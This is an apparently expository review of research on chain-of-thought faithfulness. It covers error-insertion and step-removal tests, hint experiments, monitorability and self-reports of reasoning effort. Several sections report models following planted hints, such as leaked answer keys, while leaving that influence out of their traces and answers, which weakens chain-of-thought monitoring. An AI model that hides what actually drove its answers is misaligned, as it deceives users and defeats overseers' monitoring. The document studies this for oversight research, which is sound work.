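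A question can be difficult because it requires a long calculation or because the model doesn't know the relevant facts. Among the MMLU subjects, Gemma followed errors least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in global facts (53.7%). Questions about global facts don't usually require long calculations, so Gemma may have followed the errors there because it didn't know the answer and the false statement was the best information it had. Its answers would still depend on the trace in that case, but this wouldn't be evidence that it was working anything out.

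Some of the percentages are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the study's own labels. The order of the tasks stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and 0% for school maths.

The study doesn't reliably measure how often a model corrected an error rather than ignoring it. A language model sorted these cases, and changing its instructions raised the share it labelled "ignored" from 4.0% to 89.2%.

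The DeepSeek results come from a different kind of edit, in which Jia and Mu changed steps that the model wrote after its reasoning trace had ended. If the trace was still in the model's context, the model could have taken the correct answer from it, so the low percentages don't show that the model would resist errors in the trace itself.

### What a step-removal score measures

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by removing one sentence at a time from their written reasoning. They define necessity as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Necessity was 74 to 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, but below 18% for most general-purpose models. For GPT-5.4, it was 0.1% when judging whether reviews were positive or negative and 8.8% on school maths.

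The researchers' definition of necessity doesn't support their strong conclusion that o4-mini reasons genuinely and most of the other models produce decorative reasoning. They test necessity by removing sentences from the visible response and showing the model the original question again with the sentences that remain, so the model can work out the answer afresh. The removal also leaves the hidden trace untouched, and a reasoning model such as o4-mini can write a new hidden trace before it answers.

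Low scores may also reflect redundancy. Suppose a review complains that a film is dull, badly acted and too long, and the model writes one sentence about each fault. Removing any one sentence leaves two good reasons to call the review negative, so necessity is zero even if the model used all three.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, which they consider implausible. But their formula gives 1,000 as a maximum. Two lines of reasoning are enough for a necessity of zero if either would lead to the answer on its own.

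The high scores are doubtful for a different reason. When o4-mini saw a review and a single sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. With two possible verdicts, random guesses would have matched about half the time. Reordering the sentences changed 91% of its verdicts. Most likely, many replies contained no verdict that the software could read, and the scoring counted these as changed answers.

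The researchers had already found a similar fault. Their software misread Claude Opus's answers on a news classification task, which produced a necessity of 73%. After they fixed the software, the figure was 3.5%.

Output limits can have the same effect. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), thinking at first seemed to make a model less likely to commit to a wrong answer. But in 31 of the 35 thinking runs without a commitment, the model had run out of tokens before it could answer. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens removed the apparent benefit.

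Basu and Chakraborty also argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes steps necessary. They count the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4 as a model without such training, although xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model. They classified it by its behaviour, so its low score can't count as evidence for their explanation.

A more convincing experiment changed the task but kept the same models. Three models with low scores on ordinary reviews had necessity scores of 3–18% when a review contained a single cue and 28–35% when the cues conflicted, as in a review that praises the story and criticises the acting. Removing a sentence matters more when the remaining evidence conflicts.

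### Steps that look important

A reader might hope to pick out the steps that matter by reading the trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this by measuring how much each step changed the chance that the model would reach its eventual answer:

advantage = chance after the step − chance before the step

They estimated each chance by having the model continue 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, it went back to recheck the problem setup, and the chance didn't change. The second time, it checked the coordinates of a point and found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

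Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Their main test set consists of steps written by a small Qwen3 model with thinking off, and only 1.8% of them met this standard. Language models that read the traces were poor at finding these steps, and the best scored only one ninth of the limit set by measurement noise. Training helped, but mostly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. In correct solutions, the trained models reached only 10 to 20% of that limit.

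The other 98.2% of steps may still be useful. A strong model evaluating a logical expression will get each part right almost every time. Writing down one part therefore barely changes its chance of success, but corrupting that part could ruin the answer. Advantage is low for a step the model was almost certain to get right, even if later steps use it, whereas inserting an error can show that they do.

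With thinking on, 61% of responses had a high chance of success from the first step to the last, compared with 24% with thinking off. Du and colleagues interpret this as more problems being effectively solved before the response begins. But the chance of success at the first step already takes into account the reasoning the model is about to write. A model that always solved a problem when it wrote out its reasoning, and never otherwise, would also have a high chance from the start.

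Like the error tests, these results suggest that the answer depends more on the displayed reasoning when the problem is harder. Responses to AIME problems almost always had at least one consequential step, which was much less common in responses to school maths problems.

### Whether the reasoning is in the activations

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should treat the activations as the main place where reasoning happens and the trace as a partial view of it. The paper compares this position with two others: that reasoning happens in the written text, and that extra computation helps regardless of its form.

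Wang's case rests partly on probes that can read an answer, or predict whether it will be correct, before the model has written the relevant text. Other experiments show that steering a few internal features can improve accuracy without written steps, and that models that pass activations forward instead of words can do better on some search problems than models that reason in writing. Wang accepts that not all of these experiments held the amount of computation constant, and calls the position a default that further evidence could overturn.

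The main reply is that hard problems force a model to use its reasoning trace. If a calculation has more dependent steps than the model's layers can handle in one pass, the model has to write intermediate results in the trace. Wang makes a similar concession for tasks that require explicit intermediate computation.

On such problems, the activations compute each step, and the text carries its result to the next one. Changing either can change the answer.

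Wang proposes that a fair test of the written text would change the meaning of a step while keeping the amount of computation the same. Scalena and colleagues come close to this by altering numbers in the trace, which leaves its length about the same. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer changed in 39% of runs, which extra computation alone can't explain. The experiment doesn't show that text has more influence than activations, because it includes no comparable change to the activations.

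The reply also applies to fewer problems as models improve. A larger model can do more in a single pass, so its answer may not depend on the steps it writes, even on a problem that a smaller model can solve only by writing them out.

### What this implies for effort

The same effort setting can therefore have different effects on different problems. On an easy problem, extra tokens may only restate or recheck an answer the model already has, but on a hard one they may contain results the model needs to reach its answer.

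Raising the effort setting has improved accuracy more on hard questions than on easy ones. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gpt-oss-20b answered 53.8% of the hardest third of questions correctly at low effort and 69.2% at high effort. It showed no such improvement on the easiest third.

The contrast was larger in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave GPT-5.4 long chains of "in front of" and "behind" relations. On the shorter chains, raising effort from low to high doubled the reasoning tokens from about 1,000 to 2,000 but raised accuracy only from 97.7% to 99.9%. On the longest chains, it raised the tokens from about 3,600 to 15,100 and accuracy from 64.5% to 94.0%. But on equivalent versions of those longest problems, the model used even more tokens at high effort and scored only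 65.0%. Extra reasoning can help more on hard problems, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will write the steps it needs.

These experiments measured accuracy, and none of the editing studies above compared effort levels. Boppana and colleagues, for example, ran gpt-oss-120b only at high effort. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did vary effort, but it measured disclosure. Carlon and colleagues came closest when they compared finished low-effort traces with shortened high-effort ones. They showed that the effects of cutting a trace short differ between effort settings, but they didn't change the traces' content.

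In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) studied repeated sampling, another way to use more computation. Mehta had four models write 1, 5 or 20 solutions to each of 100 school maths problems and took the majority answer. Mehta scored each solution as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.270 with one solution to 0.891 with five, while GPT-5.2's went from 0.540 to 0.510.

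Claude's jump from 0.270 to 0.891 is hard to believe. The model writes each solution without seeing the others, and each gets its own score, so producing more solutions should make the average more precise without moving it much. The jump more likely comes from a change in how the software collected or read the answers. Even a real change wouldn't be evidence about effort settings, which affect how a model writes each trace.

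A direct test would take traces that one model had written at low, medium and high effort, on problems of known difficulty, and insert the same kinds of error into each to see which steps the answer depends on. It would have to report the number of those steps as well as their share of the trace. If an answer depends on four of the ten steps in a low-effort trace and six of the 40 steps in a high-effort one, the share falls from 40% to 15%, although the answer depends on two more steps.

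The test would also have to distinguish errors the model ignored from errors it corrected. Sun and colleagues found that models check their work more at high effort, so a model at high effort might correct more of the inserted errors. If researchers counted only changed answers, they would conclude that the model relied less on its trace, when it had checked the trace more carefully.

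## Whether the displayed reasoning reveals what produced the answer

Editing a reasoning trace can show that the answer depends on what the model wrote, but not whether the trace includes the factors that influenced the answer. This is because an unmentioned factor can shape the steps that the answer depends on, as in the invented case of the two suppliers.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found this pattern in medical diagnosis. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning.) They gave Qwen3-8B patient records with entries such as age, sex and laboratory values, and asked which of ten thyroid conditions the patient had. They focused on cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing the patient correctly without writing a trace. Then they deleted one entry from the record and compared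 up to 2,000 traces written with the entry to as many written without it.

Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Other evidence and luck can account for at most 40 of those 50 percentage points, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct responses:

minimum share influenced = (p_with − p_without) ÷ p_with

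In the experiment, this minimum averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". Another language model then checked whether each trace used the entry in its reasoning or just repeated it with the rest of the record. Almost none used either entry.

The patient's sex seems to have affected the answer mainly by changing the trace, even though the traces almost never gave it as a reason. When the researchers took traces written without the patient's sex and added it only when the model had to answer, it had about 7% of its full effect. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that information can nudge the many small choices involved in writing a trace while each step still sounds plausible. For example, a patient's sex might make the model slightly more likely to consider one condition first.

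This method can't identify which individual traces the entry influenced. It also assumes that a trace should mention any factor with an effect this large. Bürger and colleagues found clear failures for only some of the entries they tested, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters.

### The hint experiment

Most measurements of disclosure plant an influence in the prompt, so that researchers know what the trace should mention. The procedure has four steps:

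1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to B.
4. Count how many of the remaining traces mention the hint as a factor.

If 200 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning traces for 80 of those 200 mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 40%. The other 800 answers don't affect the rate, so a model that rarely follows hints can still have a low disclosure rate.

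Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased models towards particular answers, for example by putting the right option in the same position in every sample question in the prompt. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations rarely mentioned the bias. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's reasoning did so 39% of the time.

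*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the option named in a written hint. A Claude grader judged that 69.7% of those traces disclosed the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to the number of parameters a model used.

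The kind of hint mattered as much as the model. Only 35.5% of the traces disclosed the hint when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation, compared with 79.4% when it was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, partly because Young worded the hints more explicitly. Some of the switches may also be unrelated to the hint. A small change to a prompt can alter an answer, and a new answer chosen at random from the other three options would match the hint a third of the time. The Anthropic study corrected for such coincidences, but Young's rates are uncorrected.

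### What reaches the final answer

Many users read only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the answers separately for words connected with each hint, using 10,506 cases from the same 12 models in which the model chose the hinted option:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
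| **Trace doesn't** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The answers showed no sign of the hint in 67.2% of cases. Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the answer. The rate was 93.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers, and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

The size of this gap is uncertain because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "pattern". A trace of several thousand tokens could easily contain one of them by chance, while a short answer is much less likely to. The prompts also asked the model to select one option, which gave it little reason to explain where the answer came from. The figures therefore don't support Young's suggestion that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but they do show that reading the final answer is a poor substitute for reading the trace.

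### How the grader changes the rate

Researchers have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran different graders on the same 10,276 cases. One searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passed any trace without a match to a panel of three language models. The other, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

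| Hint | Phrases, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The answer expected by the grading software | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| **All cases** | **82.6%** | **69.7%** |

Young also reports 74.4% for the phrase search alone, but that figure is doubtful because the paper's phrase-search rates for the five hints average about 82%.

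The two graders, a phrase search and Claude, disagreed most about the cases in which a professor suggested an answer. In a typical trace, the model noted that the professor had suggested B, then stated that careful analysis of the chemistry also led to B. The phrase search counted this as disclosure, but Claude did not. Of the 2,034 professor cases, there were 883 in which only the phrase search found disclosure and two in which only Claude did.

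The two graders agreed on 56.5% of these cases, which is hardly better than chance. If each had said yes at random at its own rate, they would have agreed on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A trace that mentions the professor passes under the definition of disclosure used here, since the professor's opinion did move the answer. But a reader of that trace would probably conclude that the opinion made no difference, so the stricter grader is detecting a real problem. Young calls the stricter standard "dependence", but this is different from causal dependence, which a grader can't establish by reading a trace.

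The choice of grader also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Claude, and OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. For DeepSeek's R1, the rate was 94.8% with one grader and 74.8% with the other, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, from a project at the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that part of that difference likely comes from which model grades the traces. When Claude 3 Opus graded R1's new traces, the rate was close to Anthropic's published number, but it was much higher when Claude Opus 4.8 graded the same traces.

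A grader can be poor even if it usually agrees with people. In one study discussed below, a grader matched the researchers' labels 80% of the time but found only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint. Most traces didn't mention it, so the grader could match most of the labels by marking every trace as not mentioning the hint.

### Newer models and correct hints

Anthropic has stated in several system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that its models now follow hints too rarely for these tests to be useful. The Redwood project tested thirty models, including ten from Anthropic, and found that all still followed some hints. The newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than the older ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed correct hints quite often.

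All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap was an artefact, because the researchers could test a correct hint only on questions the model had first got wrong, and a model may get such a question right on a second try without using the hint. When they dropped every question the model sometimes solved unaided, the median gap fell to 19 points.

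Models may leave out a correct hint more easily because they can find a sound argument for the answer and present that in the trace instead. If so, tests that use only wrong hints, as Young's did, will overestimate how often models disclose correct ones. The evidence for individual models is limited, since most had only a few dozen usable questions with correct hints. An automated research system also did much of the work, and the post's author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

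### Omission and misdescription

In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues used findings like these to argue that written reasoning should not be treated as an explanation of how a model works. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought treat it as one.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that researchers who run hint experiments mistake incomplete accounts for false ones. A forward pass combines too many influences for any readable text to list, so a trace might accurately describe some of the model's real reasons and leave out the hint. In their experiments with three small models, when adding a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint.

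To test whether those traces still affected the answer, they separated two ways a hint could affect it. P is the probability the model assigns to the hinted option. The "new" trace is one the model wrote after seeing the hint, without mentioning it.

direct effect = P(hint, old trace) − P(no hint, old trace)

indirect effect = P(no hint, new trace) − P(no hint, old trace)

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The new trace made the model more likely to give the hinted answer even when the professor's remark was no longer in the prompt. Some of this effect may be trivial, because a trace can state its conclusion and the model may simply repeat it as its final answer.

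The result shows that these traces helped produce the answers. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know why the model chose that option, because the text carried the influence without mentioning it, as it did with the patient's sex. Omitting a factor is different from stating a falsehood, but the omission can still mislead when that factor decided the answer.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined whether an incomplete trace still contains enough to detect what the model was doing. It gave models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. Each answer was a whole number that the model was unlikely to guess, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue.

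The 131 clues ranged from trivial to complex. In one, a software log gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR graded the traces by a strict standard, which required the trace to acknowledge the clue, and a relaxed one, which also accepted a trace that showed every major step of working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then adds 7. The trace fails the strict standard because it credits a dream instead of the clue, but passes the relaxed one because it shows the whole calculation.

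Models often failed the strict standard even on complex clues. But METR found only three traces that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, out of 21,272 with clues that the model couldn't work out without writing out its reasoning.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the trace, but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the trace had really solved the problem. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where that model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the cases where it hadn't. Detection worked almost as well on trivial clues that many traces didn't acknowledge. This is good evidence that a trace can be informative without being complete. A trace that reaches the right answer to a hard problem without a valid derivation looks suspicious even if it doesn't mention a clue.

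The figures would be less impressive where clue use is rare. If the models used a clue in one trace out of 100, o3 would correctly flag about 99 of 10,000 traces and wrongly flag about 376, so nearly four out of five flags would be wrong. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often.

METR's results seem to conflict with those of Bürger and colleagues, who found poor disclosure even when the model needed its trace. The results probably differ because the model needed the trace for different things. It had to work out METR's complex clues step by step, and those steps appeared in the trace. A patient's sex takes no working out, so it can influence a diagnosis without being mentioned. Bürger and colleagues suggest that disclosure becomes reliable only when a factor requires many consecutive forward passes devoted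 mainly to it, but they have not yet tested this.

### Whether more reasoning discloses more

Researchers often measure whether someone who reads only the trace can detect a particular influence or behaviour, a property they call monitorability. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a broad set of tests for it and found that longer traces are generally more monitorable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran some of these tests on a variant of Google's Gemma. The variant wrote shorter traces than the corresponding Gemma model on every test but was about as monitorable.

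Comparing models shows no clear pattern either. In *Lie to Me*, gpt-oss-120b had a median trace of 951 tokens and a disclosure rate of 84.9%, while OLMo-3-7B had a median of 3,818 tokens and a rate of 56.9%. In the Anthropic study, traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Differences between models or in question difficulty could explain both results.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, come closer to isolating the effect of length. They used three kinds of length pressure to train three small reasoning models to write less. In one test, the prompt contained information about the user's opinions, which could sway the model's advice. A monitoring model could detect this influence almost as well when the traces were up to 70% shorter. Acknowledging a user's views takes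 only a sentence, and even very short traces often began with such a sentence.

In the other test, the researchers added a misleading remark to medical exam questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong answer. The monitor's score, which combines detections with false alarms and has a maximum of 1, again fell little for most of the trained models. The exception was the lowest setting of L1, a method that tells the model in the prompt how many tokens to use. At that setting, 512 tokens, the score fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

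The short traces obscured the remark's role in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark, and the monitor judged that 40% of its traces ignored it, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often presented the remark as confirmation of its own clinical argument, in 37% of traces, up from 11%.

L1 is the part of this study most like an effort setting, because the same trained model receives different length targets in its prompt. With Qwen3-4B, a target of 3,000 tokens reduced monitorability only slightly, and targets of 1,000 and 512 reduced it progressively more. The absolute length of the trace mattered less than how much training had shortened it. OLMo-3-7B at the lowest target wrote longer traces than a differently trained Qwen3-8B, but it scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

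Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a trace helps other models predict what the model will do in similar cases. After training, it usually helped less, mainly because the answers had become less consistent. Before L1 training, OLMo-3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no diabetes for 99% of the others. After training, its traces still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably, so the traces were a poor guide to its answers for other patients.

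Repeated sampling gives a model more chances to mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava estimated how often at least one of k traces mentions it. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the estimate was close to 90% with 16 traces. This rate can be high even when individual traces rarely mention the hint. If each trace has a 10% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 will do so 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), but a user who reads one trace will usually see no mention of it. For hints hidden in metadata or in the layout of the examples, extra traces made almost no difference with the small models.

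Longer reasoning traces probably reveal somewhat more than severely shortened ones, but there is little sign that extra length helps beyond that. To test a commercial effort setting, researchers could repeat the hint experiment at each effort level with the same model and questions. They would need to compare only the questions where the hint changed the answer at every level, because high effort may help a model resist wrong hints on easier questions. Otherwise, the cases compared at high effort could be harder than those at low effort.

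### When users see only a summary

Nearly all of these measurements come from raw traces, which users of closed models usually don't see. Every GPT and Gemini model in the Redwood project exposed only a summary, as did the newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that a cheaper, less capable model typically writes the summary, which is much shorter than the trace and sometimes misstates it.

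A summary can also omit an influence that the reasoning trace mentions. If 80% of traces mention a hint and the summaries keep half of those mentions, the reader sees a disclosure rate of 40%. The reader would see the same rate if 40% of traces mentioned the hint and the summaries kept every mention.

This makes the results for recent closed models hard to interpret. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often, but their displayed reasoning rarely mentioned the hints. The models may have left the hints out of their traces, or the summaries may have dropped them. The Redwood project therefore warns against comparing these disclosure rates with those from raw traces. Providers could find out where the hints were lost by running the experiment themselves and publishing the disclosure rates for both the raw traces and the summaries.

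## What models say about their own effort

A model asked how hard it worked may repeat a setting ("my effort level is high"), estimate the effort it just spent ("I thought hard about this") or describe a method ("I checked each case in turn"). To be correct, the first reply requires the setting to be in the prompt, the second requires some record of how much the model wrote or computed, and the third requires information about the computation itself. A model can have one kind of information without the others, so a correct report of its effort setting is no reason to believe its description of its method.

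### The juice number

"Juice" is a number that some OpenAI models give when users ask how much reasoning effort they have. ChatGPT shows a label such as High, and users ask for the number to check whether the model received the effort they selected. *What Is Reasoning* presents juice as OpenAI's own name for effort, mainly on the evidence that most of the models will answer the question.

The published values are all unofficial. The first in the table comes from the leaked prompt that Willison reproduced, and the GPT-5.1 scale comes from the forum post mentioned earlier. The value of 25 comes from another extracted prompt, posted by a user in the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The last row comes from a user's test, relayed by the aggregator 80aj.

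| Date | Model and setting | Reported juice |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 for developers | 64 |
| After GPT-5.1's release in November 2025 | GPT-5.1 at none, low, medium and high | 0, 16, 64 and 256 |
| After GPT-5.2's release in December 2025 | GPT-5.2 at none | 25 |
| After GPT-5.2's release in December 2025 | GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, extended thinking | 256 in some attempts but not in others |

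If these values are right, "none" meant 0 on one model and 25 on the next. OpenAI also renamed ChatGPT's "Extended" level "High" in June 2026 (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026), so anyone comparing values over time has to match the old labels to the new ones first.

As with an effort label, a model can report a numeric setting correctly just by reading its prompt. When Willison asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity", it replied "about 3/10", which matches the 3 in the leaked prompt. It could have given the same reply even if nothing else in the system had used the number. If the software wrote a juice of 256 into the prompt and a token limit cut the trace short, the model could still report 256.

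A model can also invent a plausible number when its prompt has no juice line, and newer models may have been trained on posts that mention 64 and 256. Asking in 20 fresh conversations helps a little, because a guess is likely to vary between them. But a memorised number would stay the same, just as a real setting would, and varying answers don't prove that the effort varied. In the ChatGPT test, the model may sometimes have withheld the number, or the requests may have reached it with different settings. With an open-weight model, a developer can change the number in the prompt and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

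Users who suspected that a model's effort had been lowered have sometimes been right. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had become 40% faster for developers. In the Hacker News discussion *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex are now 40% faster*, one commenter suspected that the company had simply lowered the effort. An OpenAI employee posting as tedsanders replied that the model's weights were the same and that it produced each token faster. Another commenter then accused OpenAI of reducing effort in ChatGPT and blocking the prompt people had used to check. Around that time, OpenAI staff acknowledged that the company had accidentally reduced ChatGPT's Extended thinking time a month earlier and had restored it after users noticed.

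The dispute over GPT-5.6 in July 2026 is harder to settle. OpenAI's release notes for 8 to 15 July record no change to reasoning effort in ChatGPT. This is only weak evidence that effort stayed the same, because OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its own changelog, and staff have said the company doesn't log every small change. Codex users documented a different change in mid-July, when the context window of GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. A smaller window could worsen results on long jobs even if effort stayed the same, and a juice number wouldn't show that the window had shrunk.

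Other Codex users complained about how quickly they used up their limits. In the forum thread *Confused about Codex limit usage after GPT-5.6 release (Plus plan)*, a subscriber recalls Tibo, of OpenAI's Codex team, explaining that the limits were unchanged but Sol used more tools and had a higher juice. If this second-hand account is accurate, "medium" meant more effort on Sol than on GPT-5.5. It doesn't explain why, as the subscriber also reports, similar tasks on GPT-5.5 itself went from using 4–5% of the five-hour allowance to 9–12%.

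### Estimating tokens

A language model has no built-in count of the tokens it has written, but it can estimate the number if the text is still in its input. If a user asked an OpenAI model older than GPT-5.6 how hard it had thought, the model normally had to judge from the question and its own answer alone, because its reasoning was no longer in the input.

Some token-estimation tasks don't concern the model's own effort. In *Lost in Context* (2026), researchers gave a model a finished solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and asked it to count the tokens in the solution, excluding any used for reasoning. Another model could count them from the same text.

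*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents underestimated how many tokens a task would take when asked to predict the number without solving the task. The prompt included a worked example, which the researchers removed to check whether it had lowered the estimates. Most models then failed to follow the instructions consistently. The two that consistently followed them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated by even more, especially for input tokens.

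Input tokens are easy to underestimate because an agent rereads the conversation at every call. Suppose the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per call. After 10 calls, the agent has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10), or 110,000 tokens, and after 20 calls it has read 420,000. An agent that expects 10 calls and needs 20 will therefore underestimate its input tokens by a factor of almost four. Such an error shows that the agent misjudged the job, but it is weak evidence about whether the agent could observe its effort while working. The same applies to the choices of models that Sun and colleagues asked to set their own effort level.

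Estimates should improve once the work is under way. *TokenCast* (2026) gives its estimator a record of the calls an agent has completed and instructs it to consider how quickly the requests are growing and how much work each call gets done. This is a sensible way to forecast a bill, but even a very accurate forecast wouldn't be evidence of self-observation, because any other model could make it from the same record.

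There is better evidence that activations contain information about length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens models with seven to eight billion parameters still had to write. On natural-language datasets, the probes' error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of a statistical baseline. When the model wrote "Wait", the predicted remaining length rose by more than 70 tokens on average. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the probe's direction made its answers to school maths problems longer or shorter.

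So a model may have a rough internal estimate of how much text it has left to write. It may still be unable to report that estimate, because a probe reads activations directly, while a self-report has to be generated as text. The probe also predicts future length, whereas a claim like "I thought hard about this" is about past effort.

### The temperature test

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

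P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A token whose score is 2 higher than another's is about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5 but only about four times as likely at T = 1.5, so high temperatures produce stranger text.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models about their temperature setting. When simply asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having one. When told that it had one, it correctly judged that its temperature was low and cited the consistency of its recent responses. At a high temperature, the same prompt didn't produce an accurate report.

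Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. A model that correctly infers its temperature setting from its own text meets this definition, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. They call this a minimal case and don't suggest that it involves consciousness.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the definition is too generous. A person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly say whether they have a fever, but they haven't introspected. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that the model's process must be more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

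In the first experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The real temperature ranged from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, so the models were judging the style the prompt had asked for.

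The second experiment tested whether models could judge the temperature used to generate their own sentences better than other models could. They could not, but none of the models beat chance, so the result is little evidence for or against privileged access. Temperature is also unusually hard to judge, because the software applies it after the model's last layer and the model can infer it only from the tokens that come out. An effort setting enters at the start and can affect every later activation, so these results don't rule out self-knowledge about effort. Song and colleagues also cite work by Binder and colleagues that found privileged access in larger models after special training.

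### Hiding the effort label

To test whether a model can recognise its own effort level, researchers would have to keep it from reading the answer in its prompt. The gpt-oss models would suit this test because their effort line is visible and easy to change. A model would first write traces for the same problems at low and high effort. Researchers would then swap the effort lines, placing "low" above a high-effort trace and "high" above a low-effort one, and ask the model which level produced each trace. If it answers with the swapped label, it is only repeating its prompt.

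Next, researchers would remove the label and ask both the model that wrote the trace and a different model the same question. Both might do well, since Carlon and colleagues' classifier could often identify the effort level from a trace's first 64 tokens. The result would suggest privileged access only if the model that wrote the trace did better than the other model.

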